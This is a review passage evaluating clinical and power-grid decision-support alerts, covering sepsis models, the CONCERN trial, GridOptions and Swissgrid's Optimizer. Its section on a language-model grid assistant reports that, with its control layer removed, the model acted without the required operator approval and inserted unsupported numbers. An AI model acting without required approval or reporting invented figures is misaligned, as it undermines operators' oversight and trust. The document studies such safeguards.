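No single test can confirm or rule out sepsis, so researchers must choose a definition. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing staff the scores. Of 198,494 visits, 5,832 involved sepsis under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, and 2,366 did under a definition based on the federal quality measure. At a threshold that balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model's positive predictive value was 11.4% under Sepsis-3 and 6.8% under the definition based on the federal measure.

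The alert's measured accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. The area under the curve was 0.89 for all visits, but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and sepsis is easier to distinguish from a minor injury than from another serious illness. A hospital using the alert on its wards should therefore expect worse results than the overall figure of 0.89.

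An alert can also appear more accurate because of the treatment it prompts. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the new version went live, which suggests that the effect was small. In the silent test, nobody could react to the scores, yet the area under the curve still fell within the range of the four live sites, which also suggests a small effect.

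Conversely, software may detect the doctor's suspicion instead of the disease. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, describes this problem in the original model. It reports that the model's success at identifying high-risk patients was 87% overall, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures appear to measure how well the model ranked patients rather than its sensitivity, since the commentary also reports that the model missed two-thirds of cases.

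The second version does better on this test. When Wong and colleagues measured its performance against the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the area under the curve fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they used only scores from before the first order for cultures or antibiotics. But the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test for assessing sepsis. Doctors often order that test early, so the model seems less useful before they have thought of sepsis.

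### Noticing the alert, and alert fatigue

The same commentary reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. One likely reason is alert fatigue, in which staff respond less as alerts multiply and few of them matter. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which clinicians overrode more than 50% to 73% of medication alerts and became less likely to accept an alert as the number of alerts grew.

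Staff are right to override many alerts, so a high override rate doesn't prove that they are tired of alerts. A doctor who dismissed every alert from the second Epic version at the four sites would have been right for 74% to 87% of the flagged patients. To detect alert fatigue, a hospital would have to track how staff respond to correct alerts over time and compare that with how many alerts they receive.

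A survey at Penn State's teaching hospital shows how a poorly defined response can add to the problem. The hospital's sepsis alert used fixed rules and popped up whenever a doctor opened the chart of an adult who met the criteria. Doctors could silence it for a while by recording why the patient did not need treatment or by signing orders in a linked treatment adviser, but the alert included no explanation of this. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) reports that, among the 80 trainee doctors who knew the alert, 45% did not know how to suppress it and 62.5% complained of too many alerts and alert fatigue. Only nine had ever used the adviser.

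Of the 67 respondents who found either tool unhelpful, 75% said the alerts came up for patients without sepsis, and 69% said they came up for patients already on treatment. In the second case, the alert may have been right about the patient, but it could not detect that somebody had already responded. Only 14% of the trainees invited took part, and annoyed doctors may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages probably overstate how common these complaints were.

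### From the nurse to the doctor

Nurses often see an alert first, but a doctor usually has to order the treatment. About a third of the Penn State trainees who knew about the alert said that nurses had also told them about it. In *It Takes Two to Make It Right*, Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer (2025) worked with University Hospitals in Cleveland to study how a nurse's response to a sepsis alert affects whether the doctor then follows the required process of care.

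A hospital that records only what doctors do can mistake nurses' failure to respond to alerts for a failure by doctors. In an invented example, doctors follow the sepsis protocol for 80% of patients when the nurse has responded to the alert and for 40% when the nurse has not. If nurses respond to half the alerts, doctors will follow the protocol for 60% of patients. A manager who saw only the 60% might retrain the doctors. If the nurses' responses cause the difference, getting nurses to respond to 90% of alerts would raise the figure to 76% with no change in how doctors work. But the gain would be smaller if nurses respond more readily to the clearest cases, which doctors would treat promptly anyway.

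Two randomised trials in emergency departments measured how soon patients received antibiotics. In a Thai trial, 68% of patients with sepsis received them within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care (*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 2025).

The other trial took place at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that used the original Epic model. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned patients to standard care or to care in which the software showed staff a sepsis flag and notified an emergency pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and pharmacist, and 3.0 hours with standard care. The pharmacist may explain why a model with a poor record elsewhere sped up treatment here, since a second person could get the drug to the patient. But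 the trial cannot separate the effects of the flag and the pharmacist, because every patient in the flagged group got both.

### TREWS and the trouble with prompt responses

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) has a much better record of getting a response. Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health developed it and evaluated it at five hospitals over two years. It takes account of other illnesses that resemble sepsis, and at the hospital in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), it raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction. Across the five hospitals, it raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 visits. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours.

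Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or about 10,700 alerts. Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that the researchers later identified 9,805 cases of sepsis, and that TREWS had caught 82% of these, or about 8,000. If each alert concerned a different visit, clinicians must have confirmed at least 2,600 alerts that the researchers did not count as sepsis. The clinicians may have recognised cases that the researchers' criteria missed. They may also have accepted suggestions that they would not have thought of themselves, which would be automation bias.

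In the best-known result, mortality among 6,877 patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), after adjustment for differences between the patients. This was a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies mortality of roughly 14.3% rather than 17.6%. Smith reports that the median time to the first antibiotic order was also nearly two hours shorter when confirmation was prompt.

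The researchers compared patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly with patients whose alerts they dismissed, confirmed late or never addressed. Nobody assigned patients to a prompt or a slow response, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Clinicians confirm an alert quickly when the signs of infection are obvious, and such patients may also be easier to treat. A patient with several illnesses and ambiguous signs is more likely to get a late confirmation, and more likely to die even if treatment begins just as early. A short-staffed ward may be slow to provide other care as well as to answer alerts.

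An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that of 1,000 patients with sepsis, 600 have clear signs and a 10% risk of death, and 400 have ambiguous signs and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the clear cases and 40% of the ambiguous ones, and the alert changes nobody's treatment. Of the 640 patients with prompt confirmation, 80 die (12.5%), compared with 60 of the other 360 (16.7%). The difference is 4.2 percentage points, more than TREWS showed, even though the alert has no effect.

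The TREWS researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and how they presented, which removes part of this problem. But they could adjust only for what was in the record, and vital signs and test results may not show how puzzling a patient looked at the bedside. The commentary that criticises the Epic model calls the TREWS study a trial that reduced mortality, and credits the involvement of nurses and intensive care doctors in its design. Their involvement is a plausible explanation for the high response rate, but the evidence on deaths is weaker than the word "trial" suggests. A fair test would randomly assign some wards or patients to go without the alert.

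### Do fewer patients die?

The CONCERN early warning system was tested in a randomised trial. Nurses tend to check a patient more often and write more notes when something worries them, even before vital signs change much. CONCERN uses these patterns to predict whether the patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours, and shows everyone on the care team a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes this as making nurses' expert instincts visible to the whole team.

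Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 units in four US hospitals to show the system's icon or not. The trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, covered 60,893 hospital stays. There were 181 deaths in units with the icon and 265 in units without it, and the adjusted risk of death at any given moment was 35.6% lower with the icon (hazard ratio 0.644, 95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778). NEJM Journal Watch gives the absolute death rates as 0.55% and 0.95%, or one fewer death per 250 patients.

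Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%. This was part of the benefit if staff recognised danger sooner and moved patients in time, but some transfers may have been unnecessary. The increase also complicates the result on deaths. In this analysis, Rossetti and colleagues stopped following each patient at the first recorded event, whether that was death, cardiac arrest, sepsis or an unplanned transfer, so a patient who was transferred to intensive care and died there would not count among the 181 or the 265 deaths. Because the icon led to more transfers, some deaths may have gone uncounted rather than been prevented. Counting all deaths in hospital, including those that followed another event, would show how much of the reduction remains.

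The original report also gave an 11.2% reduction in length of hospital stay. The corrected ratio was 0.96, a reduction of about 4%, according to *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Two other large randomised trials found fewer deaths with alerts. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), software read the electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) of 15,965 hospital patients and warned physicians about those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. In the SCREEN trial, Arabi and colleagues (2024) introduced a simple rule-based sepsis alert on 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia, one group at a time. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15%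 lower with the alert.

Reviews of the whole field are less favourable. In 2022, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* concluded that automated sepsis alerts reduce mortality, but Yin and colleagues, who included only randomised trials outside intensive care, found no clear effect of any kind of system on deaths. For alerts based on predictive models, the odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, with a 95% credible interval from 0.61 to 2.31. This evidence is consistent with such alerts cutting the odds of death by more than a third or doubling them.

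The two views differ partly because they rest on different evidence. The 2026 review's main analysis of deaths included only six trials, with 13,716 observations. It left out CONCERN, which included intensive care units and reported a different kind of statistic. SCREEN was included only in a secondary analysis because of its longer follow-up, and the interval for rule-based alerts in that analysis still ran from 0.53 to 1.41. With so few trials, the calculation has to allow for large differences between systems. So there is good evidence that particular systems have helped in particular hospitals, but very little that buying a system of the same general type will help elsewhere.

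### When the alert itself does harm

An alert that staff can ignore may achieve nothing, so some designers make alerts hard to ignore. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an extreme version in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The alert was meant to stop clinicians from combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because together they can cause serious bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia to an alert group or a control group. When a clinician in the alert group ordered one of the drugs for a patient on the other, the software blocked the order and allowed very few ways to override it.

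The alert worked extremely well by the measure the researchers had chosen. After 57.2% of the alerts (111 of 194), clinicians did not place the order again within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of similar orders in the control group (20 of 148). But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had to wait for treatment they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

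At the control group's rate, clinicians would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders without the block, so the block changed about 85 decisions. It also delayed treatment for four patients, or about one harmful delay for every 21 changed orders. The trial did not measure how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled, so it is unclear whether the block did more good than harm. The alert was right about the interaction in general, but for those four patients waiting was more dangerous than the interaction, which is the same kind of conflict as the one over fluids in Henderson.

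The trial also shows the weakness of a rule that defines the action but not the exceptions. Doctors had a clear instruction but no quick way to reach someone who could approve both drugs for a patient who needed them. The researchers discovered the delays because they were monitoring for harm, which is unusual. Of the 11 studies of AI decision support in Naye and colleagues' primary care review, only two had a plan from the start to record harm to patients. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the software or overrode it.

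### Do alerts work better with a defined action?

Naye and colleagues suggest that the results were uneven because the systems supported different kinds of decisions. They found more consistent benefits where the decision followed a set protocol, as in screening, referral and the filtering of alerts. In one example, software examined routine electrocardiograms for signs of a weak heart, and a positive result prompted the doctor to consider an ultrasound scan. Doctors in the group with the software diagnosed a weak heart in more patients. The effects were smaller and less consistent where treatment depended on a patient's circumstances and wishes, as with long-term pain.

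A study of pneumonia care seems to support them. Dean and colleagues (2022), in *A Pragmatic Stepped-Wedge, Cluster-Controlled Trial of Real-Time Pneumonia Clinical Decision Support*, introduced a tool at 16 community hospitals, group by group at two-month intervals. The tool recommended whether to admit patients with suspected pneumonia, which antibiotics to give and which tests to order. Among 6,848 patients, deaths within 30 days fell from 8.6% before the tool to 4.8% after it. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, the odds of death were 38% lower (odds ratio 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.79).

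The changes in care seem too small to have prevented nearly four deaths per 100 patients. The share of prescriptions that matched the recommended antibiotics rose from 83.5% to 90.2%, and the average wait for the first dose fell by about eight minutes. Doctors also sent 46.9% of patients home, up from 29.2%, with no significant rise in later admissions. Every hospital used the tool in the later part of the study, so other improvements over the same period, or milder cases of pneumonia, may account for some of the drop in deaths.

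The other hospital studies fit the claim less well.

| Study | What the alert asked of staff | How researchers compared patients | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Evaluate and confirm or dismiss the alert | By how quickly clinicians responded | Mortality 3.3 points lower with prompt confirmation |
| MetroHealth | Respond to a sepsis flag, with a pharmacist notified | Random assignment of patients | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 |
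| CONCERN | Nothing new; staff saw a coloured icon | Random assignment of hospital units | Risk of death 35.6% lower, with more transfers to intensive care |
| Electrocardiogram warnings | Attend to a patient at high risk of dying | Randomised trial | Deaths within 90 days 3.6% instead of 4.3% |
| Pneumonia tool | Follow advice on admission, antibiotics and tests | Before and after, in stages | Odds of death 38% lower |
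| Blocked drug order | Give up the order | Random assignment of clinicians | More orders given up, but four harmful delays |

CONCERN and the electrocardiogram warnings are the clearest exceptions, because both trials found fewer deaths even though neither alert came with a particular treatment. The blocked order had the most precisely defined action, but the researchers had to stop that trial.

CONCERN may not be an exception, though. Rossetti and colleagues left the hospitals' existing policies on deterioration and escalation in place in both groups, so staff who saw a red icon already had rules about whom to call and could use them sooner. On this reading, an alert does need a defined response, but the hospital can provide it instead of the software. CONCERN might then do much less in a hospital without such rules. The trial did not test this, because all four hospitals had some policy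 on escalation.

The comparison by Naye and colleagues also has a basic weakness, because well-defined tasks tend to be easier. They called a setting "simple" only if it combined a well-defined illness, a decision that followed a protocol, uncomplicated software and little room for patients' preferences. Any of these could explain the better results. An electrocardiogram either suggests a weak heart or does not, and a scan can check the answer. Long-term pain has many causes and no such test, and a protocol would not change that.

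Researchers in the simple settings also mostly measured outcomes close to the alert, such as new diagnoses, referrals and attendance at appointments, while those in the complex settings more often asked whether patients had less pain or could work. Getting a doctor to order a scan is much easier than relieving a patient's pain, so a fair comparison would use outcomes equally close to the alert. All four randomised trials in the review had a high risk of bias, and Naye and colleagues added the classification of settings after registering their plan.

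A larger review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to the idea that the task itself matters. It covered 54 randomised trials, no two of which tested the same system in the same clinical setting. Software that recognised patterns, for example in images taken during a bowel examination, consistently improved diagnosis. The 15 trials of prediction and decision support had mixed results, which Ceccarelli and colleagues attribute to how well each system fitted into the workflow. But the task could explain the difference just as easily, since a doctor can inspect a polyp on the screen, while a prediction of sepsis concerns something that may not have happened yet.

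Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the alert and the patients the same and changing only the response. For example, a hospital could give every ward the same sepsis alert but, on half of the wards chosen at random, require a named doctor to see the patient within 30 minutes, with a second doctor on call if the first did not come. If patients did better on those wards, the defined response would be the reason, since the illness would be equally hard to recognise on every ward. The hospital would also have to count unnecessary antibiotics, harm from fluids, and patients elsewhere who waited longer because the doctor was answering an alert.

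## Decision support in power grids and other infrastructure

The published evidence on power grids and other infrastructure consists mostly of usability tests, laboratory benchmarks and companies' accounts of their own systems. Hospital researchers, by contrast, can compare wards with and without an alert.

### Common in forecasting, rare at the operator's desk

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment report published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid and that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against its risks. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They point to a precedent in the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle with.

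Much of the AI use that utilities report happens outside the control room. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes demand forecasting and deciding which equipment to maintain first. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service. Operators deciding what to do about an overloaded line have had less help. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), power engineers have limited access to automated decision support and rely on manual exploration and simulations guided by experience.

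So AI can be widespread in a utility but rare where operators make decisions, and still affect those decisions. If an AI forecast underestimates tomorrow's solar power, the operator sees a grid with room to spare and has no reason to suspect the software behind the number. Such an error may be hard to trace. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Regular figures on adoption are only beginning to appear. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission took up a requirement for utilities to report on their AI twice a year, one of the first of its kind in the country, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

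Many of the tools that would advise operators directly are prototypes. EPRI offers a public demonstration of aLLarMa, which answers plain-English questions about alarms (EPRI, 2026). Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, has run its GridCompanion assistant in a control-systems laboratory (VDE dialog, *Grid operations*, 2026). In June, a European consortium released an open-source assistant called AINETUS (Jones, *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, 2026). NESO, Britain's grid operator, has partnered with a project at Alphabet's innovation lab to bring AI into its control room (NESO, *The Volta programme*). In a separate review of software that optimises switching plans, NESO found existing algorithms too slow for same-day or day-ahead use and their interfaces poorly suited to control rooms.

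### GridOptions: several plans for tomorrow's congestion

The Dutch grid operator TenneT has put a tool of that kind, GridOptions, into service. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it the first AI-based decision support in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. GridOptions covers nine substations in a part of the Netherlands where cheap land has attracted solar parks and the lines have little spare capacity. Operators can often relieve an overloaded line at almost no cost by changing how lines connect inside a substation, which reroutes the power. But each substation has several settings, so there are far too many combinations to check by hand, and a plan has to work for every hour of the day.

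Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how the software searches for plans:

1. It calculates the load on each line for every permitted combination and every hour, both with all equipment working and with any single element out of service.
2. It keeps the combinations that stay within safe limits for longest.
3. It joins these into plans for the whole day. Each overload and each switching action adds to a plan's cost, and the software finds the cheapest sequence. It repeats this with many different weights, so some plans favour low loads and others favour little switching.
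4. It groups similar plans, keeps 20 to 30, and recalculates their loads with the more accurate simulator that TenneT uses in daily operations.

The operator sees a table that shows, for each plan and hour, the highest load and the number of substations to change, with warnings in yellow and red. Other screens show the load on individual lines and the exact switches. The operator then decides whether to carry out one of the plans. Fairly simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%.

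TenneT's first deployed version does less than this. Calculating new plans every day took too long, and operators would have had to understand a new set of plans each evening. TenneT therefore checks a shortlist of plans against each day's forecast and revises the list about once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. When no plan on the list works, the table shows overloads under every plan, which is a clear cue to look elsewhere.

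A wrong forecast gives no such cue. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that showing evidence for and against several options, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject, protects operators from relying on the software too much or too little. However, the tool calculates all the options from the same forecast and grid model, so comparing them can show which plan is best if the forecast is right, but not whether the forecast is right. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that day-ahead data usually contain errors and list checking the plans against real-time data as a next step.

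They also list voltage as a goal for later versions, since the first one searches only for low loads and simple switching. This matters because in the Iberian blackout, the steps that stopped the oscillations also raised voltage. TenneT's operators assess voltage themselves in their evening security analysis.

### An evaluation without bad advice

In 2025 a team from TenneT and two universities tested the tool in the control room with all eight of its users, senior operators who took part one at a time. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports these scores, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

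| Measure | Score | Operators | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 | Worked through 11 steps in the tool, with help if they asked |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 | Answered questions about confidence in AI and willingness to use it |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 | Rated ten statements about the tool |
| Workload | 0.0 | 3 | Rated effort, time pressure, frustration and similar demands |

Operators succeeded at a task if they found the right screen and selected the right item. Four operators did everything unaided, two asked a question near the end, two needed more help, and nobody failed. The researchers picked two of the three operators in the smaller group because they had done best in the first session. The workload of zero therefore came from skilled users trying a few tasks, and it would be a mistake to expect the same when several lines are close to their limits.

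Viebahn and colleagues point out that their test included no case in which the tool's advice was poor. Operators who accept every bad plan could score 90 on such a test, as could operators who reject every one. The result is good evidence that operators can use GridOptions, but it doesn't show whether they would catch its mistakes, which limits what TenneT can claim about safety. In the nursing experiment at Ohio State, the same display that helped when predictions were accurate did great damage when they were misleading.

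TenneT could easily fill this gap by including unannounced bad plans, such as ones that rest on an outdated forecast or require a switch that is out of service. Each operator would need to see several bad plans among many good ones, because if each of the eight operators saw only one and caught it, the result would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 31% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

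The trust score is also hard to interpret without this information. A score of 69 could be too high or too low, depending on how often the plans turn out well the next day. Viebahn and colleagues add that they would expect operators with little to do to check the AI more, and that results might differ under stress.

### Swissgrid's Optimizer: from neglected adviser to autopilot

Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, has automated a different decision. Generation and consumption must match at every moment to keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. When they differ, Swissgrid activates control energy, which means paying suppliers to raise or lower their output at short notice.

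In *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a February 2026 article on Swissgrid's website, Steiner recounts how the company's Optimizer began as an adviser that operators hardly used, because it took up too much of their time and they doubted that a machine could improve on what they had done for decades. Swissgrid first brought interns into the control room to help increase its use. Then, between January and May 2025, the company turned the adviser into an autopilot. The Optimizer now works out how much control energy the grid needs, selects the cheapest offers and activates them without operator approval. Operators regularly check and categorise the results.

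Parasuraman and Riley would have called the first stage disuse. Removing the operator's approval ended the disuse but did not show whether the operators' doubts were justified. A project manager told Steiner that the shared goal was to make the usage rate as high as possible, but a tool with a usage rate of 100% can still make poor purchases. Steiner, who works in the company's communications department, gives no figures for savings, errors or interventions by operators. The operators' checks could reveal a pattern of bad purchases and lead to a correction, but they happen after a purchase and so cannot prevent it.

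### Why balancing suits automation

Balancing a grid is nevertheless a good candidate for automation. A shortage of power can have many causes, such as a poor weather forecast or a fault at a power station, but the immediate remedy is the same for all. The cue is not ambiguous by the definition used for Hart's patient, even when nobody knows the cause. Deadlines are short, and Steiner writes that operators had all the data they needed but often no time to analyse it. The action is also limited, because the Optimizer can only choose among offers that suppliers have made. If it activates too much, the surplus soon becomes visible and a later activation can correct it.

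Congestion planning for the next day is less suitable. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, listened to TenneT's operators think aloud in two sessions. As the moment of action approached, forecasts became more certain but operators became rushed. The software's information is therefore least reliable a day ahead, when operators still have time to think.

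For sudden congestion, Koster and colleagues propose that the operator tell the software which region to search and to finish within five minutes. The operator, not the software, would still choose from the results. GridOptions currently gives operators information but cannot take such instructions from them. Nobody has yet tested whether operators would set useful limits under the pressure of sudden congestion.

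A short deadline is a poor reason to automate a response if the cue is ambiguous. In 2003, a relay registered an overload on the Sammis–Star line as a short circuit and immediately disconnected the line, which helped spread the blackout.

Even balancing may stop being a bounded task when the grid is under strain. If the cheapest control energy lies beyond an overloaded line, activating it would correct the frequency but worsen the overload. Steiner does not explain whether the Optimizer takes line loads into account, or what would make it hand control back to an operator. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI designed for statistically predictable uncertainty handles cascading failures poorly, and that organisations should therefore set bounds on its autonomy. Although they offer no field data, their argument suggests that Swissgrid should ask how the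 software would detect that the grid has left the conditions it was built for.

Other networks also leave the final choice to people. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a Swiss railway system that monitors trains and offers new routes when a disruption occurs. They also describe air traffic planning up to seven days ahead, which gives people ample time to review automated recommendations.

### A language-model assistant tested without operators

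An operator who wants to know tomorrow's highest demand, or what would happen if a line failed, may have to click through several screens. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant that answers such questions in ordinary language. They tested it on a simulated version of the Greek transmission grid with 35 connection points and 46 lines, using public data on electricity and weather.

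The language model only selects a tool and fills in details such as the date. Ordinary software does the calculation and inserts the numbers into the answer. A layer of code between the two restricts the model to approved tools and a limited number of steps, requires an operator's approval for certain actions, and requires every number to come from the data or the calculation.

The benchmark had 118 tasks, including requests with missing data and attempts to trick the model. The assistant succeeded in 93.7% of 590 runs with the main model, Mistral-Nemo 12B. The four rules also held in all 1,416 runs of a further comparison of four models. When the researchers removed the layer, the main model did not wait for approval before any of the 45 actions that required it, and 61% of its answers contained at least one unsupported number. The researchers wrote the layer to make violations impossible,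 so the perfect record mainly confirms that the code works.

If a simulation fails or lacks data, the assistant reports that no assessment is available instead of reporting zero problems. This addresses a weakness that the 2003 blackout exposed, when the operators' screens in Ohio did not distinguish between the two.

The remaining errors are harder to prevent. In 11 of 310 ordinary requests, the model chose the wrong tool or the wrong details. It once retrieved the forecast of electricity generation when asked for demand, and once gave solar power instead of wind. The numbers were genuine but were not the ones requested. Demand and generation differ only by trade with neighbouring grids and some losses, so the wrong figure could easily look plausible. The answer labels each number, so an attentive operator could notice the error. Mylonas and colleagues also plan a list of easily confused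 sources that would make the assistant ask before retrieving either one.

No operators took part in the study, so it is unknown how often they would notice the assistant's mistakes. A test script approved the proposals in their place. In three runs, the model proposed an action on one line when the request named two. The approval rule worked as intended, but it ensures only that somebody approves, and a person would have had to notice the missing line. The actions that required approval only started a simulation or a forecast, and none switched anything on a real grid. Mylonas and colleagues next plan to compare operators' work with and without the assistant, and to measure whether operators catch answers from the wrong source.

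### Agents that repair a cloud network

In Microsoft's cloud network, software agents diagnose and repair faults. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes four agents: one classifies the incident, one plans a repair, one carries it out and one checks the result. If the check fails, the system restores the previous settings.

In this design, the agents escalate an incident to engineers when their confidence is low, when the incident looks unlike past ones, when a repair could affect too many devices, or when one of the agents stops responding. The engineers receive a diagnosis and suggested actions. Malik does not say how long they have to answer or what happens if nobody does, so two of the five elements of the escalation path are undefined. The agents automatically lose authority over any type of incident in which they fail too often, which could protect against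 a gradual decline in performance.

Malik, who works for Microsoft, reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories, in minutes instead of hours. They act needlessly in less than 5% of cases, and none of these actions affected customers. Malik does not give the number of incidents or the share that falls into the supported categories. The text describes rollbacks only as "a small percentage" of attempts and shows the split between resolved, escalated and reversed incidents only in a chart.

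These omissions make the success rate hard to judge. At a 90% success rate, the agents resolve 72% of all incidents if the supported categories cover 80% of them, but only 36% if the categories cover 40%. The safety record is equally hard to judge. If 300 needless actions caused no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1%, while 30,000 without harm would put it at about 0.01% at most.

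The result would not transfer easily to a power grid in any case. Engineers can restore a router's earlier settings within moments, and the system checks beforehand that other equipment can carry the traffic, but nobody can reverse a cascade of disconnected power stations that way. The engineers' new role also matches Bainbridge's warning. Malik presents their ability to concentrate on novel failures as a benefit, but they will face those failures with less recent practice on ordinary ones.

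### Why field evidence is thinner than in hospitals

Severe events on a power grid are too rare for a trial to show whether a decision-support tool prevents them. The CONCERN trial in hospitals recorded 446 deaths, enough to detect a difference between units. Suppose that 20 control rooms each face one severe event every ten years, that half of them adopt a tool, and that it halves the risk. After ten years, there would be about 10 events without the tool and 5 with it. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would split 15 events at least that unevenly about 30% of the time, so the trial would not establish that the tool works, even after ten years and with an effect this large.

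There are also few operators to study. The eight people in the GridOptions evaluation were the tool's entire user group, so TenneT could not have recruited more. Data are often confidential because a record of a grid's weak points would help an attacker. Outside researchers therefore tend to work with public data and simplified models, as Mylonas and colleagues did.

Researchers also cannot assign half of a grid to a tool the way they assign hospital wards. Power crosses the boundary, so a switching plan on one side changes the loads on the other. A grid company could show the tool on randomly chosen days and compare line loads, but operators remember what they have learned. Some of TenneT's operators skipped the screen with the exact switching steps because they already knew them, and they could reuse Monday's plan on Tuesday without the tool. Managers would also be reluctant to withhold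 a useful tool on a dangerous day for a trial.

Unlike hospitals, grid operators can replay a past day in a simulator with a different decision. TenneT already tests candidate plans on historical days. If it published the results for days when the forecast was badly wrong, outsiders could see how often a recommended plan would have made matters worse. To learn whether operators would have stopped such a plan, TenneT would have to show them the replay without telling them how the day ended.

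## Who answers for the decision: interviews, surveys and law

Hospital staff have views about who will have to answer for the decision if a patient is harmed after a clinician and software disagreed. These views can affect whether staff follow an alert, override it or call someone.

### Risk without authority

For *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health workers at eight institutions between November 2025 and February 2026. No participant knew of any Jordanian law on the clinical use of AI. One psychiatrist expected to be liable for following a wrong AI recommendation, but did not know whether the hospital or the software company would share the blame.

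A senior cardiologist described being at a disadvantage whether the AI is right or wrong. If a doctor overrides the AI and the patient does badly, as the AI predicted, colleagues will ask why the doctor ignored it. If the AI is wrong, the doctor is still responsible as the professional. Many participants said that until the rules were clear, they would protect themselves by keeping to conventional practice whatever the AI recommended.

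An intensive care nurse said it was not acceptable on the ward to tell a doctor that the AI behind an order might be wrong, and added, "Nurses carry risk but not authority." Hart was in a similar position in Henderson.

For *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 emergency nurses at two hospitals in Shanghai between October 2025 and January 2026. All used AI tools daily, such as triage software and monitors that predict deterioration. One nurse felt more like a doctor when using the triage system, but said of taking responsibility, "I do not have the authority of a doctor."

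Another nurse adjusted the monitoring system's settings after false alarms and felt "like an engineer". If those settings included the alarm threshold, the nurse was also changing the balance between false alarms and patients the system misses. Chen and colleagues found no clear rules on who was responsible for such work.

The two studies show that nurses in very different health systems can describe the same problem, but not how common it is. Each relies mainly on one nurse's words to illustrate the gap between responsibility and authority. In Shanghai, head nurses screened the candidates, which may have discouraged criticism of the hospital's equipment. In Jordan, 17 of the interviews were in Arabic, so most quotations are translations. The analysis also mentions a probation metaphor that is missing from the quotation it describes, so the printed wording may differ from what the cardiologist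 said.

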